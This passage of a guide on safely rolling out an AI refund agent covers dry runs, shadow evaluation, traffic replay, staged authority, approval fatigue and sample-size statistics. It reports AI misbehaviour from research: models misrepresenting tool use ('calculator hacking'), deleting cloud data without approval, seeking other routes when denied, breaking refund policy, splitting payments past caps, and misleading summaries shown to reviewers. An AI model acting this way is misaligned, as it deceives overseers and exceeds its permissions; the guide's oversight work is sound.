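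A layer that updates instantly will hide a risk of duplicate refunds during the dry run. In live operation, the order changes only when the provider's confirmation arrives, perhaps a few seconds after the payment. An agent that rereads the order immediately would also see $0 there and might request the refund again. The shop should measure the usual delay and build it into the layer.

In shadow mode, an employee refunds the same customer for real. If she finishes before the agent starts, the agent finds the order already refunded and declines the request. If she finishes during the agent's run, the layer adds the simulated $40 to her real $40. The server can prevent both errors by saving a copy of the order when the request arrives and showing the agent only that copy.

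The disposable copy is worth setting up when many actions affect each other, because the shop's own code applies the rules and nobody has to imitate them. Staff have to disconnect the copy's outgoing mail before the first run. The provider's test mode has a narrower use, which is to check that the shop's payment code works. The agent rereads the order from the shop's database, so test mode prevents the false repeat only if its confirmations update a copy of that order.

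An agent with dozens of tools would need dozens of hand-written imitations, so researchers have tried having a language model write the replies. *Gecko* (2026) describes simulated tools that keep track of the task's state from one call to the next. In its tests, a model judged whether an agent had completed its task, using either the real tools' replies or the simulated ones. The judge missed 3.3% of the successes with real tools and 8.7% with simulated tools, and it missed 12.5% of the failures with both. The added error is tolerable for finding gross errors but too large for measuring a precise error rate.

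*EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of such simulators, separates predicting a tool's reply from predicting how the call changes the stored data. A simulator that is given only the history of calls must also infer the current state, and it can get that wrong too. The shop should keep the money balance in ordinary code, as the layer above does, and use a model only to invent replies that no later step depends on.

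### Staged mode and shadow evaluation

Remedies that never call the payment provider can't show whether the payment code works. Suppose the provider expects amounts in cents and the shop's code sends "40" for a $40 refund. The dry run records a correct decision to refund $40, but on the first live day the customer receives 40 cents.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout* distinguishes staged mode, which shows what a workflow would do, from shadow evaluation, which tests whether the real code for making changes behaves correctly. Shadow evaluation lets that code make changes on a safe target outside production. It is easily confused with "shadow mode", but in a shadow evaluation the agent's changes do take effect on that target.

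GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision and reviewers only need to read the proposed actions. It recommends shadow evaluation when the workflow has to update real objects to prove that it works, when duplicates or simultaneous changes are a concern, when reviewers need to inspect the resulting state, or when changes cross between repositories and may fail for lack of permission.

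The shop's questions divide the same way. Whether a photograph of a cracked lamp justifies a refund is a matter of judgement, and staff can review it from the withheld refund and the agent's reasons. The payment code determines whether a retry pays twice, and staff can test that without the model by running a few dozen prepared cases in the payment provider's test mode.

GitHub also advises keeping the shadow target thin and disposable, and treating production as the only source of truth. A copy that staff start to maintain and consult can stop matching the real orders. GitHub further recommends saving the workflow's predictions at the time of the decision rather than reconstructing them from logs later. The shop will need those predictions to score the agent.

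### What no stub reproduces

Some things appear only when an action really happens:

- Other people's reactions. A customer who gets $20 of her $40 may accept it, argue or go to her bank. If word spreads that the agent doesn't ask for photographs, more people will claim that their lamps arrived broken.
- Load. Withheld refunds never count against the provider's limit on requests per minute, so the shop won't discover that a busy Monday exceeds it.
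- Races between simultaneous writes. An employee and the agent can both read an order at $0 refunded and both pay it a second later. With only one real writer, this can't happen.
- Failures at other companies. The provider may move the money and then time out, so the agent gets an error for a refund that went through.

The shop can imitate some failures, for example by making the stub time out as often as the provider does. This is worth the trouble because, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) notes, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Staff can imitate only the kinds of failure they think of, however, and the shop will encounter the rest in the canary.

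### Replaying real traffic

A dry run also needs requests, and invented ones tend to be tidier than what customers write. Williams and colleagues tested whether old conversations could show how a new model would behave. They took conversations with a ChatGPT model already in use, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same labels to its real conversations and compared the rates. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

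The comparison covers only 13 cases, in each of which the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of them (92%), against 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

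Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would predict rates of misbehaviour better than simply assuming each rate would stay as it was under the previous model. The results for GPT-5.4 did not support it. Many rates had barely moved, which made the simple assumption hard to beat. The replay came closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

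The replay's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which kept the model and the requests the same as in real use. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests that the simulated environment caused them. The researchers estimated that with a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that realistic tool replies deserve at least as much of an operator's effort as realistic requests.

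Chat is the easier case, since a replayed coding agent could delete real files. For agents, the team used about 120,000 recorded runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by its own employees. The new model redid the last turn of each run while another model played the part of the tools, with four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any failure
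- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which harmless commands could really run
- a database of past tool calls and their replies
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and the simulated ending of a run and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, that rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so the result may overstate its realism. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, where the newer model acted as judge, the figure was 42%.

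The same system card offers some evidence that the agent version is useful. The replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severely unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees used the model, monitoring found increases of similar size. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for that model. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI assessing its own method on its own models. The chat forecasts and the later measurements also rely on the same automatic labels, so both would miss any kind of misbehaviour that the labelling model overlooks.

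A replay can miss mistakes that are rare relative to its sample. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop has a smaller sample, so it can reliably detect only more common mistakes. If it replays a month of 30,000 requests, a mistake that the agent makes once in 30,000 requests has about a 63% chance of appearing. Staff should write requests specifically to test the worst cases, such as closing the wrong account.

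For common decisions, the shop can use the same method with little effort whenever it considers a new model. It shows the model each old request up to the point where the previous agent first tried to change something, and records what the new model would do. This requires a saved copy of each order as the previous agent first saw it, because an order from last month now shows the refund that the customer eventually received. A shop that plans to replay old requests should start saving these copies before it has a second model to test.

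Recent requests are better to replay. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones. The two sets differed in more than age, but the shop has a similar problem within a single year, because few requests in June are about unwanted Christmas presents.

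## Dividing an agent's authority into stages

The shop can use dry runs and replayed requests to learn how its agent decides. Before the agent pays its first real refund, the shop also has to choose how much the agent may do. It could let the agent pay $20 but not $200, refund orders but not close accounts, or serve only 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily customers.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run networks and cloud systems. It defines each level of authority by three lists: the tools that only read, the tools that can change something, and the checks the agent cannot bypass. It also separates permission to propose a change from permission to carry it out. At an early stage, the shop could list the order lookup as a read-only tool, the refund tool as one that can change something, and an employee's approval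 as a check the agent cannot bypass.

### Six ways to widen authority

| What the shop widens | Narrow | Wider | What the narrow limit misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Refunds only | Refunds and account closures | Bad refunds |
| Reversibility | Actions that staff can undo | Actions that they can't | Many small mistakes that nobody gets round to undoing |
| Amount | $50 per order | $200 per order | A large number of small refunds |
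| Share of traffic | 5% of customers | All customers | One disastrous action |
| Group of users | Employees' own orders | All customers | Problems that employees don't have |
| Approval | An employee approves each action | Staff check a sample afterwards | Errors that the employee overlooks |

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. It also recommends human oversight of actions such as cancelling orders and authorising large refunds until confidence in the agent grows. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also classifies tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. By that standard, even the shop's order lookup carries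 some risk, because it could give a customer's address to a stranger. The server should return only the logged-in customer's orders.

An operator can sometimes make an action more reversible. If the server suspends an account for 30 days before deleting it, staff can undo a wrong closure during that time. Staff cannot take back a sent email, and the shop can recover a wrong refund only if the customer or her bank cooperates.

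A limit on refunds has to apply to the total for each order. Otherwise the agent could pay a $200 refund as four refunds of $50. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, because splitting the payment works.

### Why a percentage is not enough

A canary works reasonably well for the shop's refunds and badly for its account closures. In 30 days at 5% of traffic, the agent handles 1,500 refund requests but only about three closures. If it gets one closure in ten wrong, there is a 73% chance that all three are correct. The shop would see a month of good results, nearly all from refunds, and raise the agent's share of traffic to 100%. The agent would then close 730 accounts a year, about 73 of them wrongly.

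A percentage also limits how many customers the agent serves, but not how many it can harm. If the account tool accepts a list of accounts, one mistaken call made for a customer in the 5% could close accounts in the other 95%. The shop should first limit the type of action and the amount, then use a percentage within those limits.

When a stage is limited to a group of users, their requests may not be typical. Employees will forgive a mistake and report it, but they know the refund policy and rarely make false claims about broken items. A random 5% of customers is a better sample of the requests the agent will get later.

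### A ladder for the shop

The limits below are illustrative, and the number of cases needed to judge an error rate is a statistical question for the next section.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Cap | Who approves | Condition for entry | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report only | Read settled requests and report how it would have decided them | No effects | Nobody | The tests of the switch pass | Any side effect, after which staff turn the agent off |
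| 2. Shadow mode | Decide live requests while staff settle them | No effects | Nobody | The reports apply the refund policy correctly | A side effect gets past the switch |
| 3. Draft for approval | Draft the refund and the reply for 10% of requests | $4,000 a day | An employee, for every draft | Few disagreements with staff, and no serious ones | A serious error in a draft |
| 4. Small refunds | Pay up to $50 per order, and draft larger refunds | $5,000 an hour and $15,000 a day | Nobody up to $50, an employee above | Staff correct few drafts, the payment code passes in test mode, and a manager signs | The agent reaches a cap, pays the wrong person, or makes too many errors in the daily sample |
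| 5. Wider refunds | Pay up to $200 per order, and draft larger refunds | $5,000 an hour and $30,000 a day | Nobody up to $200, an employee above | Staff correct few of the drafts between $50 and $200 | The same as in stage 4 |
| 6. Account closure | Propose closures, each starting with a 30-day suspension | Five a day | An employee, for every closure | The shop has a reason to want it | One wrong closure |

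Each stage provides evidence for deciding whether to move to the next. In stage 4, for example, the agent still drafts refunds above $50, so staff can see how it handles them before it is allowed to pay them. The shop can also begin stage 4 with 5% of customers and add more while keeping the $50 limit.

The exposure cap of $5,000 an hour limits losses from runaway faults. Suppose 450 of the 600 daily refunds are for $50 or less and average $25. At full traffic in stage 4, the agent would pay about $11,250 a day, or $470 an hour, so even a busy Monday would stay well under the cap. A faulty loop that paid ten $25 refunds a second would reach the cap in 20 seconds. Without a cap, it would pay $900,000 in an hour.

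The same cap would never stop an agent that had started approving refunds too readily. If customers make 750 small requests a day and the agent grants them all, it pays out $18,750 a day, or about $780 an hour, and the daily cap of $15,000 stops it after roughly 19 hours. An employee who checks a sample of refunds every morning might notice earlier, and would also notice an agent that approved slightly too many refunds but reached neither cap.

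To enforce the hourly cap, the server should add up the refunds from the previous 60 minutes. If the count restarted on the hour instead, the agent could pay $5,000 at 9:59 and another $5,000 at 10:01. The server should also reserve each amount against the cap before it sends the payment. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous refunds against the same $4,980 total and send both, even if together they exceed the cap. Once the agent reaches the cap, the server holds further refunds in the staff queue and raises an alarm.

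Account closure comes last because automating it would gain the shop so little. An employee handles two closures a day at five minutes each, so even a perfect agent would save only ten minutes a day, while one wrong closure could lose a customer for good. Unless closures become far more common, the shop should stay at stage 5 and require approval for every closure.

### Going back down

Published schemes generally make it easier for an agent to lose authority than to gain it. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. A single critical error leads to immediate demotion, and any team member can demote the agent without formal approval. The agent is also demoted if the team can no longer check its work properly. For the shop, that could happen in December,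 when requests double and the employees who approve drafts are busy answering the phone.

Demotion is easier to accept when it affects only one kind of action. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair networks. The design automatically lowers an agent's level for a single category of incident when failures in that category pass a threshold. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also keeps a separate level for each skill. Its system can demote a skill automatically, but promotion requires evidence and a person's recorded decision. If the shop's agent starts sending misleading emails, the server can restrict it to drafting emails again while still allowing small refunds.

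An agent should also go back to an earlier stage when its model or prompt changes, even if nothing has gone wrong, because its record was built with the old version. The new version can run in shadow mode while the old one keeps working, so the shop loses nothing by waiting for the comparison.

### GitHub's ladder and AWS's tiers

GitHub recommends starting its agent workflows in report-only mode and then moving to staged mode, which shows previews. If previews aren't enough, the next step is a shadow evaluation, and the last is direct writes to the live system. In GitHub's guide to staged mode, users run the workflow on a real event, read the preview, adjust the prompt, and repeat until the output looks correct. The guide sets no number of runs or error limit, so promotion is a matter of judgement. GitHub (2026) announced the product's public preview only in June.

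Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published a scheme with far more numbers. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
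| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, its score has to stay above the promotion threshold throughout a window of 50 actions. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, so an agent enters T3 at 76 but leaves it only when its score falls to 71. Without the margin, an agent whose score varied between 69 and 73 would keep gaining and losing the same permissions.

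Safety also has its own minimum score, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately. Without this minimum, an agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks for everything else would have a weighted total of 80, which is in the "Trusted" range. AWS gives no figure for the minimum, so an operator who adopts the scheme has to choose one.

The two ladders differ most in what an operator can learn before the agent makes its first real change. GitHub's previews show the author which changes the agent would have made. In AWS's first tier, the gateway between the agent and its tools hides the tools that write. The agent then gets permission to write based mainly on how well it reads, although AWS also tests each new version on prepared cases in a staging copy before release. An operator could add a shadow mode between T1 and T2 to record the changes the agent would make without making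 them.

AWS describes in detail how to move an agent back to an earlier stage, which GitHub's ladder does not cover. AWS also puts synthetic cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of live traffic, so it can detect a decline in performance without waiting for a complaint.

AWS's 50-action window would be far too short for the shop. At 1,000 scored actions a day, the agent would fill it in 72 minutes, and about nine windows in ten would contain no account closure. Because the tier covers the whole agent, good refund decisions could still qualify it to close accounts. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) avoids this by setting the level separately for each skill. In its example, a sales agent may judge on its own whether a lead is promising but can only draft contract terms, even on the same call. Refunds above a threshold need approval regardless of the agent's record on other tasks.

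AWS published its scheme as a design pattern and didn't report how often agents moved between tiers or whether demotion prevented any losses, so its weights and thresholds are starting points for an operator's own tests. Other proposals also lack outcome data. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages and applies them to a customer-service email agent, but describes the example as illustrative. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change live systems, where the stages matter most.

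### What an approver has to see

In stage 3, an employee decides whether each refund goes out. A prompt that reads `refund(order=5512, amount=4000)` doesn't help her much, since she may not know that the amount is in cents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, found 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. The prompts showed a command rather than what it would do to the files. A better prompt for the lamp would be:

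```
Refund $40.00 to the card the customer paid with
Order 5512: lamp, paid $40.00, refunded so far $0.00
Customer's reason: arrived broken      Photograph: none
Policy: photograph needed above $30
If approved: the money goes out now and the shop can't recall it
Customer will then read: "We have refunded $40.00 to your card."
```

The third and fourth lines let her notice that the agent forgot to ask for a photograph. The server should fill in the facts from the shop's own records and show the agent's explanation separately, because the agent may have misread the order or an attacker could have caused a misleading summary. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that present harmless-looking summaries to human reviewers.

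She should be able to accept, reject or correct the amount. Her approval should cover only this order, amount and card, and lapse if any of them changes. If she rejects the refund, the server should hand the order to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies them permission. For example, the shop's agent might offer $40 in store credit instead.

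### When approval becomes automatic

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the largest measurement of it. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

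Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Even so, 13.6% would need a very large correction to look like a dependable safeguard.

Fatigue isn't the only cause. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had given it. Those who had to review each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, and 18 prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone. Many of the unwanted actions looked helpful. In this group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but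 only 21% let it announce their trip publicly.

Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. With these rules, they saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The result still counts against the idea that people will read carefully if they get fewer prompts.

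There is still a case for asking reviewers for approval less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 50 requests and then gets steadily worse. The reviewer let through 39% of dangerous actions when the system sent every action for review, but only 22% of dangerous actions got through when it sent just the riskiest 72% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that more approval requests can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in this way. The Singapore Consensus describes a consultation response in which Microsoft similarly argues that people should review only actions with a higher impact or more uncertainty.

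This is a reason for the shop to keep stage 3 small. At 10% of requests, the agent produces 100 drafts a day, or 50 for each of two employees. At 100%, each would have 500. The server can also enforce simple rules, such as the one about photographs, and leave the employees the cases that need judgement.

Tired approvers also make the agent look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong and the employees catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. They will reject one or two drafts, and the shop will conclude that the agent errs about 1% of the time. AWS's safety score has the same weakness because its upper limit depends on how often operators reject actions. If they reject 30%, the score can be at most 70, but if they approve everything without reading it, the limit disappears.

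The shop can measure the problem by planting a few drafts with known errors, for instance four among each day's 100. The server never pays these, even if somebody approves them. If the employees catch most of the planted errors, their approval is some evidence that a draft is correct. If they don't, the shop should reduce the number of drafts or improve the prompt before it promotes the agent. It should also tell the employees about the planted drafts, since they will otherwise find out and feel deceived.

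### Promotion as a change of setting

With a separate switch for each type of action, the shop can store a stage as a few lines of settings that the server reads before every action. Stage 4 might look like this:

```
refund:
  mode: live            # off, dry_run, draft or live
  max_per_order: 50
  above_max: draft
  max_per_hour: 5000
  max_per_day: 15000
close_account:
  mode: off
```

To promote the agent to stage 5, a manager changes 50 to 200 and raises the daily cap. To demote it to drafts, anyone on duty changes `live` to `draft`. Neither change needs new code, so the shop has already tested the software that runs at the new stage. GitHub similarly has a separate staged setting for each type of output, and the author can set a maximum for each type in the same place, such as five new issues.

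*The Agentic Company OS* keeps these levels in a versioned file that records what changed in each promotion, and it rejects any changes to the levels from an agent. The server should also reread the settings after an approval, in case a colleague has turned refunds off in the meantime.

The shop could instead write the stage into the prompt: "You may refund up to $50." Kamath, Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), using simulated retail and airline agents that had the company's policy in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. In one case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy forbade it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the money there.

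When the researchers checked each tool call against formal rules before it ran, both models conformed 100% of the time, which is nearly guaranteed because the check blocks any call that breaks the rules. The agents also completed more tasks correctly, 75.2% instead of 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the system reported what was wrong and let them try again. Newer models may follow written policies better, but the shop would have to test each one, while a limit in the payment code applies to all of them.

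Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, go further and treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. One of their rules fits in a line:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The system blocks any protected action that has no approval. This guarantee holds only if the system catches every action and records approvals accurately, so the agent must not be able to write the approval record itself.

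The $50 limit is still worth mentioning in the prompt so that the agent doesn't promise a customer $80, but the server enforces it either way. The server also has to enforce the limit when one agent passes work to another. AWS gives a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain, so a read-only agent can't get a refund paid by asking a more trusted agent.

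## Deciding when an agent is ready for the next stage

In the shop's ladder, the agent may start drafting refunds once it has few disagreements with staff, and may start paying them once staff correct few of its drafts. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, so the shop has to decide what number counts as "few" at each stage.

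### Scoring a shadow run

Shadow mode gives the shop two decisions on each case, one from an employee and one from the agent. The shop can score them like this:

1. When a request arrives, the server saves the order as it stands and runs the agent with all effects withheld. It stores the action the agent proposes, along with the versions of the model and the prompt.
2. An employee settles the request without seeing the agent's proposal.
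3. The server compares the two actions field by field: whether to pay, how much, and to which card. It ignores the wording.
4. For each disagreement, a reviewer gets the facts of the case and the two actions, labelled A and B in random order. The reviewer marks each action right, wrong or unclear, and rates how serious any error is.
5. Reviewers also check a random sample of the cases on which the agent and the employee agreed.

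The labels keep the review blind. A reviewer who knew which action came from the agent might side with a colleague or with the machine. The agent's written explanation would reveal which action was the agent's, so the reviewer should see only the fields.

The shop also has to know where each "human" decision came from. GitHub advises recording whether a person or an automated process made a correction, and whether the team trusts that source, because not every later edit is reliable evidence. A refund might come from an employee who read the request, from the retry job, or from a bank that reversed the payment, and only the employee's decision belongs in the comparison.

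Huo and colleagues point out that the same request can have several acceptable answers. If the policy lets staff offer either a refund or a replacement lamp, a reviewer shouldn't count the agent's choice as an error just because a careful employee chose differently.

An employee may also know something that isn't in the file. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes an agent that helps run a company's recommendation system, reports that operators sometimes acted on reasons nobody had written down, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. The agent's diagnoses sometimes made sense on their own but broke business rules it couldn't see. So after the blind verdict, the shop should ask the employee about any decision the reviewer marked wrong.

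### One thousand cases

Suppose the shop scores 1,000 requests. The agent and the employee agree on 940 and disagree on 60. Of those 60, reviewers find the agent wrong in 35 and the employee wrong in 20, and they can't settle the other 5.

The employee was at fault in a third of the 60 disagreements, but a manager who saw only the 94% agreement rate might count them all against the agent. Based on the review, the agent's error rate is at least 3.5% and the employees' is at least 2%. The agent was at fault in 35 disagreements. The margin due to chance is about 1.96 × √35, or 12 cases either way, so the true rate of such disagreements could be from 2.3% to 4.7%.

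The agent looks worse than the staff, but the evidence is weak. If the two were equally prone to error, each of the 55 settled cases would be as likely to favor the agent as the staff, and a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur about 6% of the time. Another thousand cases would probably resolve the question.

The comparison can't reveal mistakes that the agent and the employee both made. If staff have stopped asking for photographs of broken items, and the agent doesn't ask either, the two agree and the server reports no problem. Reviewers therefore need to check a sample of the agreements. If they check 100 of the 940 and find two wrong, about 19 of the 940 are probably wrong, and the agent's estimated error rate rises from 3.5% to about 5.4%. The reviewers should judge each case against the written policy, since they may have picked up the same habits as their colleagues.

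It also helps to know how much disagreement is normal. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a company that trained a small model to take over decisions from a larger one. The company tested whether the small model matched the large one's recorded decisions about as often as the large one did when run again, and it also had people do a blind review. The shop can do something similar by having a second employee decide 100 of the cases independently. If two employees disagree on 5% of requests, an agent that disagrees with them on 6% is close to the best score this comparison can give.

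### Which errors, and whose

A total of 35 errors doesn't tell the shop whether to promote the agent. An invented breakdown might look like this:

| Agent's error | Cases | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a refund that was due | 17 | The customer complains, and staff can still pay |
| Paid a refund that the policy forbids | 13 | The shop loses about $40 each time |
| Chose the wrong amount | 4 | The shop or the customer loses a few dollars |
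| Sent the money to somebody else's card | 1 | The customer has no refund and a stranger has her money |

The shop should delay the promotion until it knows why one payment went to a stranger. It can weigh the cost of the other 34 errors against the staff time the agent saves. Account closures need a separate tally because the 1,000 refund requests included no closures.

The shop should also calculate the error rate for each customer group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers wrote in Spanish, and the agent was wrong in 11 of their cases and 24 of the other 900. The overall error rate is 3.5%, but the rate is 11% for Spanish requests and 2.7% for the rest. The shop could promote the agent for English requests and leave the Spanish ones with staff. If it compares twenty groups, however, one or two may look bad by chance, so it should confirm the difference on new cases before acting.

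A shadow run can reveal problems in the shop's own systems as well as errors of judgement. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan for a first agent. It says the practice reveals, among other things, missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without anybody noticing. If a clerk has always fixed wrong prices by hand before paying a refund, the shop finds out when the agent leaves those prices uncorrected.

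In stage 3, where staff approve drafts, the usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of proposed actions that staff accept. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) uses it partly because it credits valid actions that differ from what the employee would have done. The rate is weaker evidence than a blind score, since the employee sees the agent's proposal first and may approve it without much thought. It can also exclude minor steps. In that study's system, the model can carry these out by itself to save time, and the log then contains feedback only on the critical steps.

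### How many clean cases are enough

For the worst errors, such as paying a stranger, the shop hopes to find none at all. A clean record can't prove that the error rate is zero, but it can rule out high rates. Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability p on each case, and the cases are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the next. The chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The shop looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

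```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The last line follows because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n clean cases, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. This means an agent with a higher rate would have handled all n cases without an error less than 5% of the time.

| To rule out a serious-error rate of | Clean cases needed | Time for refunds (600 a day) | Time for account closures (2 a day) |
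|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About two hours | 30 days |
| 1% | 299 | Half a day | 150 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 days | 4 years |

These times assume that the agent receives every case. In a canary on 5% of traffic, the agent takes ten days to reach 299 refunds and about eight years to reach 299 closures.

An agent that makes no errors in 50 actions, the length of the window in AWS's scheme, could still have an error rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, an agent that closes 730 accounts a year would close 42 of them wrongly. Similarly, even if all 100 agreements the reviewers sampled had been correct, up to 3% of the 940 agreements could still be wrong. That is 28 cases, nearly as many as the 35 errors the shop found.

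To rule out a 1% error rate, the shop needs 299 cases if it finds no errors and 473 if it finds one. In the example above, the agent made one payment to a stranger in 1,000 cases, so the true rate could be as high as 0.47%, which would mean almost five such errors a day at full traffic.

Checking the cases is often harder than collecting them. At three minutes each, 299 cases take about 15 hours to check.

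The shop can test the agent on account closures faster by replaying old ones. It handled 730 last year, and if it saved each account as it looked before closure, the agent can decide 299 of them in an afternoon. A replay is weaker evidence than a live run. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, ranks replays of past incidents below shadow runs because replays are realistic but keep the benefit of hindsight. The shop's archive of closures omits every account that staff rightly left open, so the replay needs some of those too.

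### What the shop can afford to get wrong

An exposure cap limits the damage from errors before anyone knows how often they happen. With a cap, the shop can begin a stage before it is sure the agent is safe, provided it could absorb the damage if the agent turns out to be unsafe.

At full traffic in stage 4, the agent pays about 450 refunds a day, averaging $25, under a daily cap of $15,000. For a canary on 5% of customers, the shop would scale the cap down to $750.

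| Small refunds for | Clean cases so far | Error rate not yet ruled out | Expected loss per day at that rate | Most the agent can pay in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of customers | 50 | 5.8% | $33 | $750 |
| All customers | 50 | 5.8% | $650 | $15,000 |
| All customers | 299 | 1% | $113 | $15,000 |
| All customers | 2,995 | 0.1% | $11 | $15,000 |

More evidence reduces the expected loss, but only the cap reduces the worst case. Even after 2,995 clean refunds, a faulty software update that night could cause losses up to the cap. After 50 clean cases, the shop could reasonably start the 5% canary but not a full release, because the canary risks $33 on a typical bad day and $750 on the worst.

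The worst case also depends on how soon somebody notices. If nobody checks the refunds from Friday evening to Monday morning, the agent could pay out close to three daily caps, or $45,000 at full traffic. A shop that can afford to lose only $3,000 over a weekend should set the cap at $1,000 a day or have someone check on Saturday.

A cap on payments doesn't prevent wrong refusals. An agent that refused every request would never come near $15,000, so the shop also needs an alarm for an unusual share of refusals. Some harms also have no sensible price. A limit of ten emails an hour does little for a customer whose address the agent has emailed to another customer. For such actions, the shop needs evidence that the agent is reliable or an employee's approval.

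### Confidence from past operation

Engineers faced the same problem with driverless cars, whose worst errors are rarer and kill people. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Kalra and Paddock used the formula above to calculate that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

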